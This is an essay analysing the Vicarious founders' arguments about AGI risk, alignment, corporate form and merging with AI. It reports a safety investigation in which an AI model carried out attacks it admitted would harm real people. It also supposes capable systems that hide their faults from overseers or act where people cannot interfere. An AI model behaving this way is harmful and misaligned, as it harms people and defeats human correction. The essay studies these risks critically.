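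George thought commercial value would lead companies to share their progress, but it can also lead them to conceal it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an example. Anthropic gave METR a great deal of access and let it publish its main conclusions about risk, but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". A company in a race has an incentive to advertise what its product can do and to conceal how it achieved this, which is often the more useful information for judging how close AGI is.

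### Understanding a harm and wanting to avoid it

George's point about the ocean-drying robot is partly right. Drying up the oceans would take detailed knowledge of the world, and a machine with that knowledge would surely know that people need the oceans, and probably that whoever asked it to deal with a spill meant only the spill. This is a good objection to stories in which a brilliant machine destroys the world because it misunderstood an order.

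It does not deal with a machine that understands an act would do harm and does it anyway. Knowing that an act would do harm is a belief about the world, but what a system does also depends on what it is trying to achieve. Suppose training has left the robot trying to remove as much water as possible. Knowing that people would object then gives it no reason to stop, though it may give it a reason to work where they cannot interfere. A cleverer robot would be better at avoiding interference as well as at understanding the objection.

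People can have the same gap between knowledge and motive. A textbook on AI safety from the French centre CeSIA gives the example of psychopaths, who know right from wrong but do not care. Evolution took a very long time to give most people's brains mechanisms for picking up social norms, and an AI will lack them unless its builders find a way to add something similar. This is particularly awkward for Vicarious's approach because the company took its principles from the neocortex, while the drives that make people care about one another depend heavily on older parts of the brain.

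Researchers call the problem of getting the motives right alignment. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) defines it as whether a model "reliably acts as intended", including within the limits it has been given. In tests for that investigation, reported in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that an AI model frequently carried out an attack even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. The case is not a perfect match for the ocean-drying robot, because the model also frequently reasoned, on poor grounds, that its targets were simulated, so some of the failure may have been in what it believed while acting. Even so, the model's ability to give the right answer about a harm did not reliably stop it from causing that harm, as it would have to for George's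 argument to hold.

His claim about common sense has the same problem. He wrote that researchers must get computers to operate "according to common sense and expectation" before reaching even the first level of AI. But having common sense is different from behaving as people expect. If he meant that AGI will need a practical understanding of the world, he was probably right, but a system could have that understanding and still pursue the wrong goal. If he meant that nobody could build AGI until it behaved as people wanted, he gave no reason to believe it. A badly behaved system can still be very capable, and its builders may find it profitable enough to keep using while they work on its faults.

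If AGI is defined to include good behaviour, something dangerous might arrive before AGI does. The models that found the weaknesses in cryptography came from a field whose public systems still could not design one useful test for METR's staff. A system evidently does not need all-round human judgment to do serious damage.

### Learning safety step by step

George's most durable argument, which he left mostly implicit, is that if AI develops in steps, researchers can learn how to make it safe by building it. They can find out what goes wrong at each step and fix it before taking the next. David McAllester, a machine-learning professor in Chicago who took the long-term danger very seriously, similarly expected the early stages of AGI to be safe and to provide "an excellent test bed" for ways of making later systems friendly.

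This has become roughly the default plan at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to *All technical alignment plans are steps in the dark*. Superintelligence does not exist yet, and real systems behave in ways that theorists would not have guessed, so the laboratories experiment on the strongest models they have. The UK institute's investigation is a good example of the method working, since it started from a real failure that did no harm, and the institute has since tightened the security of its tests. On this point George looks wiser than critics who wanted the whole problem solved in theory first.

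The last step is the weak point. Researchers can correct a model less capable than they are, because they can usually see what it did wrong. What they learn may not apply to a system more capable than its overseers, which might hide its faults or do something nobody can undo. The same post concludes that every technical plan for safe AI has this gap, including the theoretical ones, and that the sensible response is to make each step much smaller.

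Software that reads distorted letters has essentially no goals, so Vicarious could learn very little from it about controlling a system that has them. Phoenix could reasonably have said in 2015 that a small company at that stage had nothing useful to test. But learning by building makes the eventual system safe only if someone does the safety work once there is something to test, and neither founder said publicly at the time how Vicarious would know when it had reached that point.

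In a later podcast interview with Daniel Faggella, George said again that people would notice problems as AI developed and adapt to them. They can do this only if AI progresses slowly enough for them to finish dealing with one system before a much stronger one replaces it, and publicly enough for people outside the companies to see what is going wrong.

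## Phoenix's interviews on the risks and benefits of AGI

In the interviews he gave while running Vicarious, Phoenix talked much more about what AGI could do for people than about what could go wrong with it. When interviewers raised the dangers, he answered, usually in a few sentences. His answers were less detailed than George's essay, but he argued more forcefully than George did that it would be wrong to put off building AGI, because people are suffering for lack of it.

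### Danger and jobs, 2015 to 2018

In January 2015 Phoenix told Fortune (2015) that AI would be "incredibly valuable" in dangerous jobs such as cleaning up the Fukushima reactor, treating Ebola patients and building on Mars. George used the first two examples in his essay later that year, and Phoenix was still using them in 2018. All three examples are modest, since a robot could do these jobs without being more intelligent than the person it replaced.

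When ZDNet raised the fear of AI in 2016, Phoenix pointed out that there had also been scare stories about nanotechnology and DNA sequencing, and even about steam engines coming to life and taking over towns. But he said every new technology also brings real risks, so developers have to test it "to make sure it's safe and it behaves as you expect". He thought AI might need more safety work in the future, but the research was "at a really early stage now". This is close to George's view that the problem could wait, and less dismissive than Popular Science's conclusion that the founders were not considering superintelligence.

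In his April 2016 conversation with High, Phoenix weighed the risks of AGI against its rewards. He and High also discussed how AI might replace more jobs than it created and what new economic and social arrangements could soften the change.

Two years later he was more optimistic about jobs. In *The Futurists*, an April 2018 episode of the PBS interview programme *In Principle*, he said that 3,000 years of labour-saving inventions had left the world with more people, better lives and more kinds of job than ever. He said everyone had expected the cash machine to wipe out bank tellers, but there were now more tellers than ever. In fact, the number of tellers in the United States grew for decades after cash machines arrived, but had been falling since about the end of the 2000s. Phoenix acknowledged that he might be wrong to take comfort from history, and said he wanted people to watch the effects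 on work "really, really closely".

Phoenix probably sounded more cheerful on PBS because he was talking about the robots of the next few years, which he called incremental and narrow, rather than AGI. The lesson he drew from history does not extend to AGI, because a machine that could do everything a person can would also be able to do any new jobs it created.

Phoenix told the programme's hosts, Michael Gerson and Amy Holmes, that stories of AI enslaving humanity made good films but were "far from how it works". He described AI as a tool that compared new data with a large set of old data. That was a fair description of most AI in 2018, but not of what Vicarious was trying to build. Phoenix then defined AGI as AI that can reason about cause and effect, imagine many possible futures and act on what it imagines, which is much closer to what worried Musk. He added that AGI would need intelligence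 but not "anger and vengefulness". That is true, but the paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical AI, is dangerous without either.

Bill Gates, who had sided with Musk in 2015, appeared on the same episode. Gerson asked whether he, like Musk, put AGI in the same category as a pandemic or bioterrorism, and Gates said, "I really don't."

### The case for building AGI soon

Phoenix made his main argument most bluntly on the podcast of Sue Heilbronner, an executive coach. He said there was a "moral imperative" to build human-level AI, because every day without it a tremendous number of things go wrong that really smart AIs could have prevented. In Freethink's *Meet the startup developing human-level artificial intelligence*, a short film about Vicarious, he said such systems could help cure cancer, invent fusion power and make space travel cheap "in hours or days".

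His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Human-level AI could solve problems that have defeated people for decades.
2. Until someone builds it, those problems will go on killing people and making their lives worse.
3. Delay therefore costs lives.
4. Developers can keep the risks acceptably low by taking care.
5. So they should build it as soon as they can, taking care as they do.

Phoenix left the claim about care largely unstated, but the conclusion does not follow without it.

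The claim about benefits also requires more than human-level AI in the ordinary sense, since adding one competent researcher would not cure cancer in days. In Freethink's *Five insights*, Phoenix attributed the benefits to speed and scale. An AI could read everything ever written about cancer and run experiments without sleeping, using 800,000 robotic arms in a giant warehouse. Even if it were no smarter than a human, he said, it would think "30,000 years worth of thoughts for every second that passes". But clinical trials have to follow patients for months or years however fast the AI thinks, so "hours or days" was probably never realistic for medicine.

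A machine that fast would be superintelligent for most practical purposes. In the minute a supervisor spent reading its latest proposal, it would do another 1.8 million years' worth of thinking. Phoenix could not reasonably count the benefits of such a machine while treating its risks like those of a steam engine, and George's essay made the same mistake.

Phoenix also called human-level AI "the last invention anyone would need to create". The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make. Phoenix left out Good's condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

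The main objection to his argument is that a delayed benefit still arrives, whereas nobody can undo a catastrophe that kills everyone or permanently takes control away from people. About 60 million of the world's more than 8 billion people die each year. On the very generous assumption that AGI would prevent every death from the day it arrived, a year's delay would mean about 60 million more deaths, or about 0.7% of everyone alive. If only the deaths of living people count, waiting a year is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of everyone dying by more than about 0.7 percentage points. If people not yet born count too, a much smaller reduction would be enough.

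Someone could accept this and still refuse to wait, because they might think the chance of catastrophe is far below 0.7% or that a year's delay would do nothing to reduce it. The second reason is serious, because extra time only helps if people use it to make AI safer, and a small company that stops on its own barely slows the field. But a small company's limited effect on the field also weakens the moral imperative, since Vicarious could save few lives by hurrying if other companies would build AGI at about the same time anyway.

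Phoenix's closest reply to the objection in these years was his comparison with earlier scares, which does not answer it. People survived the accidents of the steam age and learned from them, but nobody could learn from an accident that killed everyone. Nuclear power, which he also mentioned to ZDNet, is a better comparison, and a regulator has to license a reactor before anyone can switch it on.

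### What he meant by care

Phoenix's most specific suggestion was testing, but on PBS he gave a good reason to doubt that testing is enough. When asked what people could do with the technology but shouldn't, he named autonomous weapons, which he called "the worst idea I've heard in a long time". He objected even to a drone armed with a bow and arrow. He argued that all software has bugs, so someone will eventually find one and take control of your army. Gerson suggested planning for the vulnerability, but Phoenix replied that you can't plan for it.

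This is a strong argument, and it applies to more than weapons. If no amount of testing makes it safe to give a drone a bow and arrow, it is hard to see how testing alone could make it safe to give an AGI 800,000 robotic arms. Phoenix could answer that a laboratory robot is not built to kill, which would be reassuring about a robot with one narrow job but much less so about a system meant to do anything a person can.

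Holmes asked whether governments should regulate AGI in particular. Phoenix said "absolutely" and called for good standards and agreements about abuses of technology, but the only law he proposed was one against autonomous weapons. Such rules deal with people who misuse AI, but do not help if well-meaning builders lose control of it, the danger Musk had described on CNBC.

Freethink called Phoenix and his team "mindful of the risks" but did not describe anything they had done to address those risks. However, Vicarious had made one formal commitment to put another goal ahead of profit.

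### The flexible purpose corporation

A flexible purpose corporation (FPC) was a type of Californian company whose directors could pursue a stated social purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Zonebourse's company database entry *David Phoenix* calls the company "Vicarious FPC, Inc." This is good evidence that Vicarious was an FPC, since the law that created the form, California Legislature's *Flexible purpose corporations* (2011), required the name to include those words or an abbreviation. The law took effect in January 2012, so Vicarious, founded in 2010, must have adopted the form later. Vizologi's *Why Vicarious sys's Business Model is so successful* gives "Vicarious Systems, Inc." as a later name, which might mean that the company gave up the form. But the company was already using the name Vicarious Systems in 2011, so Vizologi may have listed the names in the wrong order.

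ZDNet wrote that Vicarious "isn't registered as a for-profit", which is misleading. An FPC has shareholders and can pay them profits, and it pays the same taxes as an ordinary company, according to Gibson Dunn's *California Adopts Two New Corporate Forms to Advance Social Benefits* (2011).

Phoenix told High that Vicarious had chosen to put social good ahead of investors' returns and that more companies should do so. On PBS he said the company was trying to create a society in which all humanity thrives, much more than to make money or raise its share price. He wanted the benefits to be broadly shared, and thought social good and profit went together because a thriving civilisation has economic value that a business can capture. They often do, but the company's legal form matters when they conflict, for example if safety work would delay a profitable product.

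In that situation, directors of an ordinary company risk a lawsuit if they sacrifice too much of the shareholders' return, but directors of an FPC could give the company's special purpose whatever weight they thought right. Vicarious's board could therefore have legally held back a dangerous system at the investors' expense.

But the form did not require the board to do this. Under the 2011 law, a director "may consider" the purpose, and outsiders had no right to sue if the company ignored it. The purpose did not have to concern AI safety either, since the law accepted aims as different as charity and the good of the company's own suppliers. Holders of two-thirds of each class of shares could also agree to change the purpose.

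The reporting rules could have helped an investor who wanted to keep an eye on AI. Every year an FPC had to tell its shareholders what it had done for its special purpose, how it measured the results and what it had spent, and it had to publish this report online. If Vicarious had chosen safety as its purpose, Musk and the public would have had a yearly report on it. However, a company with fewer than 100 shareholders could skip the reports if its shareholders voted to waive them, so Vicarious may have been able to avoid reporting.

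California renamed the flexible purpose corporation the social purpose corporation from 2015, and California Legislature (2014) left existing share certificates valid. According to Adler & Colvin's *Goodbye Flexible Purpose Corporation Hello Social Purpose Corporation*, a law firm's newsletter, directors now had to take the social purpose into account, but only as they deemed relevant, so they still decided how much weight to give it.

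A benefit corporation, which California introduced at the same time, is somewhat stricter. Its directors must consider how their decisions affect society, and shareholders can go to court if the company neglects its public benefit. Peterson reported in *Musk’s xAI Incorporates as Benefit Corporation With ‘Positive Impact’ Goal* that Musk's xAI originally took this form in Nevada. The Harvard Law Review argued in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that even the more elaborate arrangements at OpenAI and Anthropic "may not be well equipped for ensuring AI safety". Vicarious's form was weaker than any of these. It gave conscientious directors some useful legal protection, but could not make other directors act conscientiously.

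### From Asilomar to merging with AI

Phoenix signed the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), 23 short statements from a conference in California that January. Several match what he told PBS the next year, including those on sharing AI's benefits widely and avoiding an arms race in autonomous weapons. Others go well beyond anything he said in interviews, calling for developers to cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, for efforts against catastrophic risks in proportion to their expected impact, and for strict controls on AI that can rapidly improve itself.

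The principle about catastrophic risks, if taken seriously, answers the argument from benefits. A risk's expected impact is roughly its probability multiplied by the harm, so even a small chance of losing everything calls for a great deal of effort. But the principles set no thresholds and are not binding. They also say that investment in AI should come with funding for research on making it beneficial. When Vicarious raised $50 million that July, Phoenix told Axios that the money would let the company build commercial products.

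Phoenix joined Fifty Years in September 2023. In its announcement, Fifty Years said that fulfilling AI's potential would mean advancing its "core capabilities" and applying it to clean energy, ageing and faster science. Although the wording is the firm's, it repeats Phoenix's earlier argument about AI's benefits and, like that argument, does not mention catastrophe.

By 2026 Phoenix was talking about the danger quite differently. In *Why humans should merge with AI*, a TED talk in Vancouver, he urged people to "eat the AI". According to Recall's summary of the talk, *Why Humans Should Merge with AI* (2026), he said that when people who build AI were asked whether there was more than a 10% chance of it killing most of humanity within 20 years, nearly all of them raised their hands. He said that companies and countries were racing to build the most advanced systems without putting safety first,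 and that AI would replace people if it stayed separate from them.

Phoenix's emphasis changed between 2016 and 2026, and so did his view of the risk, as he came to think catastrophe was more likely and closer. In 2016 he thought that AI might need more safety work one day, and in 2018 he dismissed the *Terminator* story. In 2026 he treated the replacement of humanity as the likely result of carrying on as before. He could fairly say that he had always allowed for this, since he had told ZDNet only that the research was at an early stage, which was no longer true by 2026. His signature on the Asilomar principles also shows that he accepted the possibility of catastrophe in 2017.

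Phoenix also came closest in this talk to answering the objection about permanent loss. He accepted that the loss could be permanent, but thought that how to slow AI down was the wrong question. The Future of Life Institute had drawn the opposite conclusion in September 2025, when it called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. If the people who raised their hands are right, the case for delay is strong. A year's wait would be worth the lives lost in the meantime if it cut the risk from 10% to about 9%. Phoenix may be right that the race makes such a pause hard to arrange, but that is a reason to work on arranging one and does not show that merging would be safer.

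Phoenix bases his case for merging with AI on an analogy with biology. About two billion years ago, one cell took in another, which became the mitochondrion, the part that now powers complex cells. He argued that people and AI are due for a similar union, and that phones, watches, smart glasses and brain implants are steps towards it. An article that the Center for Genetics and Society (2026) reposted quotes him as saying that people will hold out for a while, but "the advantages of integration will be hard to compete with". The article's writer sees good reason to doubt that any such change is imminent.

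Competition might well push people to merge with AI, but that would not make the merger safe. An AI with bad goals would be more dangerous if it were connected to its user's brain. The analogy also doesn't guarantee that people would be the cell that eats the other, and Phoenix's own figure from the Freethink interview makes that look unlikely. If an AI can do 30,000 years of thinking in a second, a human merged with it would contribute almost nothing to their joint decisions. The competitive pressure that Phoenix expects to cause the merger would then favour AIs that worked without a human.
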